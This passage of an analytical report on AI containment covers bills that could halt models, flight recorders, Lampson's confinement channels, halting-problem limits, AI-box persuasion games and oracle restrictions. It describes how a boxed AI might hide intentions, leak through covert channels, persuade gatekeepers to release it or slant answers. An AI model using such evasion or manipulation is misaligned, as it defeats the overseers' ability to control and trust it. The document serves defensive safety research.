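Anthropic's own draft bill sets a stricter test. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) reports that a judge in Washington could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. A sudden rise in the speed of research would not meet that test by itself. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder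 to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it.

The draft SAFE AI Act comes much closer to what the plan needs. Hashim and colleagues explain that, under the act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. A federal agency called CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

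These powers are a legal form of controlled ascent. Until the company and the government have a measure of growth they both trust, inspectors could check a limit on computing power more easily than a limit on capabilities.

The SAFE AI Act would also give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The power would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. The government could therefore order a halt long before it had evaluators inside the companies to tell it when one was needed. At METR's latest rate, AI time horizons would double five times in those 18 months, a 32-fold increase.

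Two other bills in Congress would also let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. None of these bills has become law.

California may act sooner. In December 2026, state lawmakers introduced a package that would temporarily ban self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). From April 2027, a bill called SB 27 would slow AI research at the largest developers by limiting the share of their computing power they could spend on frontier AI research and making them wait before using a new model to speed up that research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who are not neutral because they advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, think it could meaningfully slow AI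 development (*Analyzing SB 27*, 2026).

No American law could stop a copy of a model in a country that refused to cooperate. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose to deal with this by controlling chips. The United States and China would lead a coalition that located the world's AI chips and monitored their use. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, less than some existing models needed, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms.

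This system would let governments halt work at many sites at once when an alarm went off. It would take a long time to build, so it would have to be in place before the takeoff began. Scher and colleagues admit the political will is missing. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had a different name when it published Yudkowsky's 2001 text. In that text he doubted that anyone could halt AI worldwide. He wanted anyone who claimed to be able to stop the growth of computing power to get the world to give up nuclear weapons first, as a test case.

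## Moving the saved system to sealed hardware

Once the shutdown has worked, the makers have a stored copy of the system and nothing running. They can keep the copy switched off and inspect it, run it on the sealed hardware with self-improvement disabled, or run it there and let it keep improving.

### Switched off, frozen or still improving

A copy that stays off can't send messages, make plans or respond to the people examining it. The dangers are mostly ordinary ones, such as someone stealing the file or running it without permission. But a large AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers, and people can find in them only what they already know how to look for. They may discover some structure in the system without learning what it would do in a given situation.

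A frozen copy runs but can't improve itself. The people studying it can observe its behaviour and restart it from the same saved state as often as they like. For example, they can ask a question, wipe the session, change one word and ask again. But the copy is as capable as the system was at shutdown, and it can use all of that capability through any channel they give it.

Freezing a system is also difficult. Today's language models usually don't change their own weights while they answer, but a model that can keep notes, or write and run programs, may still become more capable, so its makers would have to remove those abilities too. *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* recommends similar restrictions for systems that haven't taken off yet, including strict control over their code, time, data and hardware, and perhaps no new data without a person's approval. The frozen system would keep the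 intelligence its makers want to study.

Only a copy that keeps improving can show a takeoff in progress, including which changes come first, whether the gains run out and whether the system's goals drift. It is also by far the most dangerous kind of copy to run. The makers built the box for the system as it was when they put it in, and the more it improves, the sooner it is likely to get out. They would have little reason to let the copy improve before they had inspected it and run it frozen.

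### The flight recorder

An AI whose goals have gone wrong might decide to hide this and look normal from then on. Anyone watching it live would have only a moment to notice the decision. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* proposes a "flight recorder" so that people could still find the decision later.

The recorder depends on deterministic hardware, on which the same state and input always produce the same next state. If the makers know the system's starting state and every input it received, they can run it again and rebuild its exact state at any past moment. They have to log all outside data and every change programmers make to the code, and record the time of each to the nearest tick of the computer's clock. They also have to be able to reset the clocks, because the system may have read them.

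Rerunning the system from the beginning would confirm that nothing reached it except what is in the log. Yudkowsky thought the search for hidden intentions was the more important use. With a recorder, people have unlimited time to look for the state in which the AI first thought of hiding something. The AI would have to hide that thought from the tools available at the time and from every tool invented later.

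The log should be on write-once storage, which neither the AI nor the staff can alter, and the recorder should capture each input before it reaches anything the AI controls. The makers can catch hidden intentions only if the recorder has been running since the first version of the AI that could read its own source code, and they can verify the whole history only if it has been running from the beginning. They can add the box after the alarm, but they must install the recorder before it.

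Replaying the log runs the system again, so it should be done on sealed hardware. But a replay is safer than a conversation with the system, because the system receives only its old inputs and repeats what it did before, so it can't detect or react to the people now studying it.

Yudkowsky expected the recorder to be very expensive. A full rerun takes as much computing as the AI has used since its creation. For a three-year-old project, a rerun could take three years on the original hardware, which might no longer exist.

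Regular snapshots of the system's state would shorten the wait. Three years of weekly snapshots divide the history into about 156 stretches, each with a known starting state, so 156 sets of the original hardware could check all of it in a week with the same total amount of computing. If hidden material stays in the system once it appears, and the makers have a tool that can detect it, they can find the week in which it first appeared by repeatedly halving the range, which means testing about eight snapshots. They can then replay that week and look for the decision.

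The tools may be a bigger obstacle than the computing. Yudkowsky wouldn't fully trust any analysis tool that the AI could have touched, so programmers would have to write the tools without its help, which he expected them to find extremely onerous. This would be harder now that AI writes most of the production code at a lab like Google DeepMind. Modern hardware also isn't automatically deterministic, because chips working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Forcing a fixed order can slow them down.

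He concluded that only very large, well-funded projects could afford a flight recorder, and that it would reduce their anxiety far more than the risk. He still thought it was worth having for those that could afford one.

Saving only snapshots takes far fewer resources. Snapshots will probably miss the moment of decision, but anything the AI has hidden in one stays hidden only if no future tool can reveal it. Yudkowsky also describes a "poor man's flight recorder", which the AI helps to build while its goals are still good. It automatically summarises the AI's thoughts in readable form and writes them to a record that nobody can change. The recorder works only if the intention to hide something appears in the summary, a person recognises it, and the summary reaches the record before the hiding begins.

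### The confinement problem

Computer scientists were trying to run untrusted programs safely long before there were AIs to box. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives private data to a service program that somebody else wrote. The customer wants the program to do its job without passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem. He wanted rules that would stop any program from leaking data, whether or not it was trustworthy.

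He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel:

- Storage channels are places where the program can write something and another program can later read it.
- Legitimate channels exist for a good reason but can carry more than people intend. His example is the bill for the service, since its owner sees the amount.
- Covert channels aren't meant to carry information at all. If a program's workload affects how fast a shared computer runs, for instance, other programs can notice the changes.

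Lampson thought that operating systems could block the misuse of storage fairly easily once their designers had found every channel that allowed it. But he doubted that there was a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system.

His first rule is that a confined program must not keep anything from one use to the next. The makers can ensure this for the frozen copy by restarting it from the same saved state each time. A copy that goes on improving would soon break this rule, because it has to keep its improvements.

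A program that never called another program would be fully isolated, but Lampson considered this impractical because even ordinary input and output involve the operating system. Confinement therefore requires trusting the operating system and confining any untrusted program that the confined one calls. For the legitimate and covert channels, he proposed masking, in which the customer determines what appears on each channel. For example, the customer can work out the bill from published prices, so the program can't use the amount to send a message. The operating system then makes the program conform, slowing it down if necessary.

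Masking can take a lot of resources, so for customers who can tolerate some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting how much information the covert channels can carry instead. If the makers hold all leaks from a box to one bit per second, a system whose stored state fills a terabyte would need more than 250,000 years to copy itself out. But it could still send about 1,800 words of English a day.

Boxing has one advantage over Lampson's problem. His program has an owner outside waiting for the data, but a boxed AI may have nobody listening unless it made arrangements before the shutdown. A machine that shares nothing with other computers also avoids the covert channels that depend on sharing. But the makers still have to read the results, so at least one legitimate channel remains.

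### What the box has to do

Confinement protects secrets, but the makers also want to learn from the system and need to be able to trust what they learn. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists six requirements for a container in which people can test an AI with unknown abilities and motives.

| Requirement | Aim |
|---|---|
| No unintended channels | Developers know exactly what the system can receive from and send to, including by radio interference or leftover data |
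| Trustworthy records | Logs show the computation that actually took place, and the system can't edit them |
| Reliable checks | Tripwires halt the system if something looks wrong, and it can neither remove them nor study them in detail |
| Reproducibility | The same inputs give the same result, so people can repeat a test with more instruments attached |
| Secure reset | The hardware returns to a clean state after each test |
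| Test isolation | Experiments that run at the same time or on the same hardware can't exchange information |

An air gap, where a computer has no connection to any network, helps mainly with the first requirement, although people often picture a box this way. It doesn't protect the records or undo changes that the system has made to its own hardware. Babcock and colleagues also warn that developers may connect the machine to something to get round a technical problem.

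An AI can probe its containment without wanting to be free. In one example, developers train an AI to get the highest possible score in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already used bugs in the game to skip levels and run their own code. A capable AI might treat the computer running the game as another part of the game to exploit. People would find this out by testing the AI, so they have to make the test safe before they know whether the precautions are necessary.

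In 2016 no available software met all six requirements. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, reported that every major program-isolation product they examined had had critical flaws discovered within the previous two years. They saw no reason to think any of these products would withstand an intelligence greater than human, so they proposed nesting several different kinds of barrier, with alarms to detect a breach of the inner ones. If the system gets past one barrier, the makers can shut it down before it starts on the next.

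They regard containment as a tool for testing AI while people work on its goals, not as a long-term solution. That fits this plan fairly well, since the makers seal the system to study it.

### Security against usefulness

Researchers learn the least from the safest box. Babcock and colleagues divide containment into three grades by how much it burdens the people working on the project. Light containment is about as much trouble as installing ordinary security software. Medium containment slows the work noticeably but keeps costs within the same order of magnitude. It might include special hardware, extra supervisors who practise with drills, and a rule that the AI can't build up knowledge of its researchers from one run to the next. Heavy containment is meant to hold even a superintelligence, for example by limiting it to a few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order.

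Twenty such answers carry at most 20 bits, enough to pick out one possibility from about a million. The answers could settle questions the makers had prepared in advance, but they wouldn't let the system explain an idea the makers had never thought of.

In their 2016 paper, the three researchers judged light containment unlikely to be enough for an AI that had already shown it could improve itself, as every system in this plan has. They also expected competing developers to reject heavy containment because it would make them fall behind. Heavy containment is somewhat easier to accept for a saved system, which no longer does the company's work, because it slows only the study of that system. Rivals would still keep working in the meantime.

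The system's knowledge causes another conflict. The 2017 guidelines advise keeping certain information away from a contained AI, such as personal details about its researchers, books on psychology, and manuals for its own hardware and software. This advice is hard to follow under the plan, because a system boxed this late already knows a good deal about people. The makers can still keep it from learning what happened after the shutdown, including how the box works, if they kept the design out of its reach. But to repair its goals, they may need to teach it more about what people want, which could also help it manipulate people.

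A large AI is also harder to isolate. The guidelines assume that it will run on many connected machines in one data centre, with a trusted program on each machine to control the untrusted AI beside it. Existing isolation tools weren't designed for this. Most large models also run on graphics chips, which are hard to isolate because the software that operates them is complicated and needs deep access to the hardware. The sealed hardware for a frontier model is therefore more likely to be part of a data centre than a computer in a locked room.

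### Limits on computing power

The makers can also give the system less computing power. In the 2000 message that Fabulich quoted, James Rogers argued that an AI has to obey the same laws of physics and mathematics as everyone else, so controlled growth should be feasible. A cap on computing power illustrates his point, because however clever the system is, it can't perform more operations than its chips can.

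If more computing power makes a system improve faster, capping that power should slow its improvement. In the earlier example of self-accelerating growth, the system took about 2.3 months to become eight times as capable. If the speed of improvement is proportional to computing power, the same gain would take about 23 months on a machine with a tenth as much. A cap also helps with a frozen copy, because the copy produces less each day for people to check.

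The saved system needs a certain amount of memory to run, which limits how small the machine can be. Better code can also make up for a cap on hardware. At the recent pace of improvement in developers' algorithms, a tenfold cap would lose its effect in about two years, and a system in a hard takeoff would presumably make such improvements much sooner. The cap is therefore more dependable when the system can't change its own code.

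### The argument from the halting problem

Some computer scientists have argued that perfect containment is mathematically impossible. The best-known version of this argument, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), builds on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single method can do this correctly for every program and input.

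Suppose that somebody had written a perfect harm checker. Given any program and any input, it would always finish, and it would correctly report whether running that program would harm people. The proof shows that such a checker would also solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world. If T ever stops, the new program then does something harmful.
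3. The new program harms people if T stops, and never harms anyone if T runs forever.
4. Give the new program to the harm checker. Its answer reveals whether T stops.

The checker would therefore do what Turing proved impossible, so it can't exist.

To apply this to containment, Alfonseca and colleagues first assume that a superintelligence can run any program. They then call it containable only if some method stops it whenever it would do harm *and otherwise lets it act*. Such a method would need the perfect checker, so they conclude that people must accept at least a small rate of error.

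The makers can't escape this result by using a smarter checker, such as a second AI that oversees the first. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that every machine is a physical object and that physics, as far as anyone knows, allows no machine to compute anything a standard computer couldn't compute with enough time and memory. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) extends a related limit to an AI system that people use to verify whether other programs will enter "harmful" states.

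### Particular programs and cautious boxes

The proof concerns a checker for every possible program, but the makers have only one system in their box. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge raised this objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, for example, is predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), though otherwise very pessimistic about boxing, also accepts the proof only for arbitrary programs. Fox disputes the even broader claim that Rice's theorem, a standard extension of Turing's result, settles such questions for every trait of a machine.

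Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated the objection, which is why they assumed that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER replied that engineers could build an AI that runs only some programs. But the original paper argues that an AI restricted in this way couldn't help with epidemics, poverty or climate change.

That may be a good reason not to restrict a finished product, but the makers don't need a boxed copy to end poverty. They can block a frozen copy from running new code and stop it after a fixed number of steps, which leaves it far from able to run arbitrary programs. A copy that keeps improving itself writes and runs new programs, so the proof applies to it much more directly. This is another reason to disable self-improvement first.

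The other weak point is the requirement to allow everything harmless. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) studies gatekeepers, which are procedures that read a program's code and decide whether it may run. A reliable gatekeeper can't approve every safe program, but it can approve only those it can prove safe and reject the rest, including some that are harmless. Some ordinary software already works this way. The Linux operating system has a verifier that lets small programs run in its core only if it can prove them safe. In a method called proof-carrying code, each program must come with a safety proof that a computer can check.

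A box that runs only what it can prove safe can reject many safe systems. Pérez-Acle applied a very simple rule to every possible machine in a small mathematical model. The rule accepted no unsafe machines, but it accepted only 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states and 47.3% of those with five. A better rule would accept more, but the box would probably still reject most of what the makers of a complicated AI would like to run.

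According to the same paper, watching a program can prove that it has done something forbidden, but not that it never will. A program that has behaved well so far may still misbehave at the next step. One of Pérez-Acle's examples searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and misbehaves only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved.

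Leaks are even harder to check for. Here, a program leaks if its public output ever depends on a secret. Two runs with different secrets may give the same output at first and different output later. If one run stops producing output, nobody can always tell whether it has halted or is only slow. So no general method can confirm every case in which a program leaks, or every case in which it is leak-proof.

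A time limit makes all these questions answerable, because the makers can run the program for the whole period and see what happens. But Pérez-Acle proves that any check that is always right takes about as long on some programs as running them would, so the makers may as well run the program in a box that blocks the forbidden action.

In practice, most programs are easy to judge. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million at random, and 1.6% of those whose behaviour could be determined were unsafe. Watching the first 128 steps was enough to catch every unsafe one. But any given checker can be defeated by some program, such as one that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. A hostile AI might write such programs deliberately, so the random sample is reassuring only about systems that aren't trying to get past the check.

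Turing's result doesn't prevent anyone from building a strong box. A box can block every message outside the approved channel without anyone having to predict which messages would be harmful. Lampson took this approach in 1973, when he set out to confine all programs without judging any of them. Turing's result matters much more if people want to let the system out. Alfonseca and colleagues begin with an AI in a perfect box and ask whether experts could verify that it was harmless before releasing it.

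Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues also acknowledge that people manage without such guarantees elsewhere. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, they point out that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a nuclear war, yet people use their phones anyway. They doubt that people could be as confident about a superintelligence, whose behaviour would be much harder to predict. Their doubt is reasonable, but it is based on what such a system might be like, and the halting problem adds little support for it.

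### What formal verification can cover

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does exactly what a written specification requires. The box will be easier to verify than the AI, because the software that controls the box can be small, it doesn't need to change, and people can write it so that a proof is possible. CSER mentions that researchers have already formally verified an operating system.

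For a box, it would be useful to prove that every message passes through the filter, that the system can't write to the log, and that the machine stops after a set number of steps. Pérez-Acle advises people who write such rules to require an observable action, such as recording a signed statement before the program acts. Evidence can confirm that the program did this, but no finite record can confirm that a program will never do something.

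Proofs about the AI itself are much harder, though not always impossible in principle. Melo, Máximo and colleagues observe in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation on each input and then stops. If its inputs have a fixed length, somebody could in theory try them all. But a 100-word question is about 4,800 bits long, so the number of possible inputs has 1,445 digits.

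Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as it appears. A second program judges the output and, if it fails, replaces it with a harmless one. This guarantees that everything leaving the box has passed the judge, but somebody still has to define what the judge should accept. The guarantee can fail if the network runs in a loop, as AI agents do, because the system may never produce an output to judge. Limiting the total number of steps solves this.

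A real computer has finite memory, so the halting problem doesn't strictly apply to it. Melo and colleagues argue that this helps little in practice, because the number of possible states doubles with every extra bit. One megabit of memory allows about 2 to the power of a million states.

Even a perfect proof covers only what the specification mentions, so it can't show that a channel nobody thought of is closed. It also assumes that the chips behave as their makers describe, though Babcock and colleagues note that some computations have caused memory errors in real chips. And a proof that only approved text reaches the screen doesn't cover the mistakes people may make after reading it.

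The makers could use proofs that the AI wrote, an exception to Yudkowsky's rule against tools it has touched. Finding a proof may take great skill, but a small program that people wrote can check each step, whoever found the proof. People would still have to write the statement to be proved. Only the checker should read the proof, since a long one gives the system room for a message to human readers.

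## Talking to a boxed system and deciding on its release

The makers of a boxed AI can learn from it only if some information gets out, and any information that gets out can influence what they do next. Dan Fabulich made the first point in 2000, when he compared an AI cut off from all communication to a space heater. The philosopher David Chalmers made both points in 2010.

Chalmers suggested that makers first create very intelligent machines in a simulated world, watch them, and decide later whether to give them access to the real one. He called the ideal version, from which nothing can leak, the leakproof singularity, but argued that it is impossible or at least pointless. The makers have to observe the simulation to get any use from it, and observing it lets out information that affects them. They also keep some way of letting the systems out, because many of the benefits depend on doing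 so. A system that can influence the makers may therefore get them to let it out.

Information that leaks into the box can also help the system get out. Chalmers thought that an AI far beyond human intelligence wouldn't need to talk to anyone if it had human texts to learn from. It could work out how its observers think, then act in whatever way would lead them to release it. He advised makers to avoid communication and to reveal as little about people as possible. The plan's makers can't follow that advice, because their system learned about people before they boxed it. But Chalmers was more hopeful about the early stages, which the plan aims for. He thought people could reasonably expect at least an initial period of observing the system then without giving up control.

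Computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011) proposes a protocol that might delay harm from a boxed AI while still letting people benefit from it. Simple programs with no means of releasing the AI would handle all contact with it. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy considers long-term, secure confinement unlikely, but hopes to give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution.

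### A visitor without a key

Members of the SL4 mailing list argued about the same dilemma in June 2001, the month *Creating Friendly AI* came out. Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of Wikipedia, imagined a boxed superintelligence that Yudkowsky has done his best to make Friendly, though nobody is sure he succeeded. In the scenario, Wales goes into the box for 30 minutes to talk to it. He has no key, so he couldn't release the AI even if it persuaded him to. He is armed, and at one point tells the AI that he is going to fire 11 rounds through its processor.

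Carl Feynman replied on June 15 that keeping an AI in a box is easy if you never intend to let it out. He said an effective jail must also be able to release its prisoner, and asked when that should happen. He then told a story in which the AI gets out even though everyone is suspicious.

The boxed AI is always very nice to its visitors and never asks to leave. The first visitor comes out with stock tips that make him a billionaire, and the second with advice that saves her marriage. The third has a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The fourth has spiritual insights that bring peace of mind to thousands of followers, and the fifth has the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia.

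The requests to let the AI do more come from its visitors. The billionaire offers five billion dollars if the AI is allowed to run a mutual fund, and the wife wants it to counsel other couples by telephone. The mathematician wants to collaborate on more theorems. The guru's followers plan a vigil on the owners' lawn until they can consult the AI in person. The pharmacologist wants to give it a brain scanner, a chemistry lab and patients. Feynman asked whether the owners could resist this pressure, and whether their board, the government or a system administrator with a backup tape would. After its release, the AI soon controls billions of dollars and has thousands of people's trust, and nobody can do anything about it if it stops being nice.

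Feynman concluded that people should build an AI to be Friendly from the start. He thought an AI could also gain control over people's minds, but he left this out of the story because some people disagreed.

His argument requires only that the AI is useful and that outsiders know it is. Wales's rule protects against a weak-willed visitor, but someone else can still release the AI, and that person will hear from all the satisfied visitors. The makers could keep the results secret and admit only a few of their own staff. Fewer people would benefit, and the pressure to release the AI would come from colleagues and investors instead of a crowd.

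### The AI-box experiments

In 2002 Yudkowsky began testing the claim that a person who had decided to keep an AI in could always say no. He played the AI, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper in a private text chat. The first two gatekeepers, Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, both let him out, although Yudkowsky had offered them $10 and $20 respectively to keep him in.

These games had only two agreed rules, secrecy and a minimum length of two hours. Yudkowsky published a fuller set after the second:

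- The AI player can't offer the gatekeeper anything in the real world, such as money.
- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking someone into typing the words doesn't count.
- The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character.
- The AI player decides the result of any test within the game. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that this is one, and it is.
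- The gatekeeper decides alone and can't consult a committee.
- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky wanted secrecy partly to stop readers from telling themselves that a winning argument wouldn't have worked on them. The secrecy also prevents anyone else from checking how he won. He accepted only gatekeepers who favoured boxing a transhuman AI and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

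He won three of five games, according to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford. The five gatekeepers weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, three wins in five would be compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%.

Other people's results are also mixed. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports winning one game as the gatekeeper and another as the AI, then changing the rules because they seemed inadequate. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game in which the gatekeeper let the AI out. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost after 2 hours and 20 minutes against a gatekeeper who kept having to check with somebody else. By then the AI player had obtained, within the game, the medical databases of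 the 500 top American hospitals, constant video from people's phones and the release of some nanobots. The rules count this as a win for the gatekeeper, although in reality the box would have failed.

A win for the AI player shows that someone who was sure of refusing can be persuaded within two hours by another human alone. This refutes the claim that anyone can always say no, but it doesn't show how often trained staff would give in. A gatekeeper in a game has little to lose by opening the box, whereas a real one might be risking everyone's life. But a real gatekeeper would also have to hold out for months, against something that might be much more persuasive than Yudkowsky. A loss for the AI player is even less informative, because it shows only that one human failed to persuade another.

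Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which the AI has to convince several gatekeepers. If each had a 60% chance of giving in, independently of the others, all five members of a committee would give in only about 8% of the time. The chance would be much higher if they all heard the same good argument or faced the same crowd outside.

### How persuasive language models are

Controlled experiments can now replace some of this guesswork, though until recently their results were unclear. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. The standardised difference was 0.02, and researchers usually consider 0.2 small.

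Models did better than people in newer experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an August 2025 experiment in which conversations with four leading models moved participants' views on immigration by 0.203 scale points on average, compared with 0.135 for a video of a human advocate. But the video lasted a minute at most and wasn't interactive, so the conversation itself may explain the gap. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals written by models raised slightly more money than appeals written by people.

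The best evidence comes from a much larger project, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which included four experiments and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated it again. They didn't know whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The table compares each group's effect with that of a chat about a non-political topic.

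| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. No individual human persuader was estimated to be more persuasive than the AI was on average. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

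In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional canvasser. So AI persuasion affects actions as well as opinions, at least when little is at stake.

These participants had no particular reason to resist, whereas a gatekeeper would know what was in the box and have orders to keep it there. Shifting someone's view on a policy by 13 points is also much less than getting them to open a box. And the researchers had told the models to persuade people, so the results don't show that a model would try to persuade anyone unasked. But the models were ordinary commercial ones, and the boxed system may be more persuasive because it has been through the start of a hard takeoff.

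The AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested normally replied in under a second, with 294 words on average. When they limited it to the debaters' pace, about 55 words every minute and a half, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The same limit would be easy to impose on a boxed AI, since researchers running a study for months can wait for slow answers. But the gatekeeper would still be talking every day to something as persuasive as a champion debater.

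Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was also almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. The makers shouldn't rely on a gatekeeper to notice lies during a conversation.

When the researchers asked again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is a reason for the makers to wait before acting on a gatekeeper's recommendation, with no further contact between the gatekeeper and the system in the meantime. The decline is less reassuring if the gatekeeper talks to the system every day, because the experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

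### Restricting questions and answers

Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom looked for ways to make such conversations safer when the system is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Armstrong goes through the main restrictions in his own shorter paper. The table gives the purpose and main drawback of each.

| Restriction | Purpose | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of "yes", "no" or "undetermined" only | Slows any attempt to manipulate people | People have to ask more questions, and each answer is another chance to pass a hidden message |
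| A reset after every run | Prevents some long-term plans | The system can't build on earlier sessions |
| Simulations inside other simulations | Adds false levels of reality between the system and the world | Helps mainly with highly technical questions |
| Less information going in | Keeps the system ignorant of the outside | Nobody can tell how much a question gives away |
| Random checks of its answers | Measures how trustworthy it is | People must be able to solve the questions themselves |
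| Traps baited with something it wants | Catches betrayal early in development | Almost useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise them |
| Several different oracles with the same question | A lie works only if they all tell the same one | The makers need several systems with different motives |

Restricting an AI to simple answers limits the information it can send less than it seems to. A choice among three answers carries about 1.6 bits and a probability given to three figures carries about 10, so one probability can replace six of the simpler answers while revealing about the same amount. A narrow channel also doesn't make the content safe, because an AI limited to "yes" and "no" can still steer research by choosing which to give.

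Yampolskiy tried to deal with that by allowing only what he called "safe questions", which a person could answer without the AI and which have two possible answers that seem equally likely beforehand. In his example, a scientist has two promising cancer treatments that would each take three years to test, and asks which to try first. Whatever the AI says, the scientist could have made the same choice by tossing a coin. A truthful answer saves three years half the time, or a year and a half on average.

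This works well for one question, but over many questions the AI would be choosing a path that a person tossing coins would almost certainly not have taken. Also, few of the makers' questions would qualify.

Random checks are more practical, provided the makers choose which answers to check only after the system has given them all. If they check 1,000 answers and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all the answers are wrong. That is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but if the system tells a single lie in 100,000 answers, checking 1,000 of them has only a 1% chance of catching it.

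Comparing several oracles is especially difficult under this plan because the makers have one saved system. Copies of it have the same motives, so they would probably tell the same lie. The makers could compare its answers with those of a separately built AI, but that AI would probably be less capable and unable to judge the hardest answers.

The makers could also combine several restrictions. *AI that doesn't want to get out*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical AI that has a week to invent a cure for AIDS inside a sealed space of 10,000 cubic metres. It has to leave the cure in a paper book that contains no computer code, and then switch itself off. One commenter thought this sounded safe but doubted that the AI would find the cure. Others pointed out that people outside would try to break in, and that someone else would build an AI without these limits.

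Armstrong found the exercise discouraging, though he still thought an oracle safer than an AI that acts freely. He expected the most progress from work on the AI's goals. For instance, an AI might be indifferent to how its answers affect people, and so have no reason to slant them. The system in this plan already has goals, so the plan's makers would have to change the system before they could rely on such indifference.

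### Boxes that check one another

If people can't judge the system's answers, perhaps other systems can. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes putting several very different superintelligences in separate boxes, unable to talk to people or directly to one another. Each can propose changes to itself and submit a proof that its goals are good, and the others judge these submissions without seeing each other's verdicts. A system gains reputation for correct verdicts and loses it for wrong ones. If the others detect a hidden message in a submission, the protocol deletes the system that submitted it. A system is released if it has a high reputation and several other high-reputation systems accept its proof.

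Somebody still has to determine which verdicts are correct. Negozio compares this to a professor whose students say they missed an exam because of a flat tyre. If the professor asks each student separately which tyre it was, they will agree if they are telling the truth and probably won't if they are lying. The protocol therefore treats the largest group of systems that usually agree with each other as honest, and takes that group's majority vote as the correct verdict.

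Suppose each honest system makes a mistake on 10% of submissions. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Negozio assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees only half the time, as if by chance. By his formula, 500 shared judgements would then be enough to identify the honest members of a group of ten with less than a 1% chance of error.

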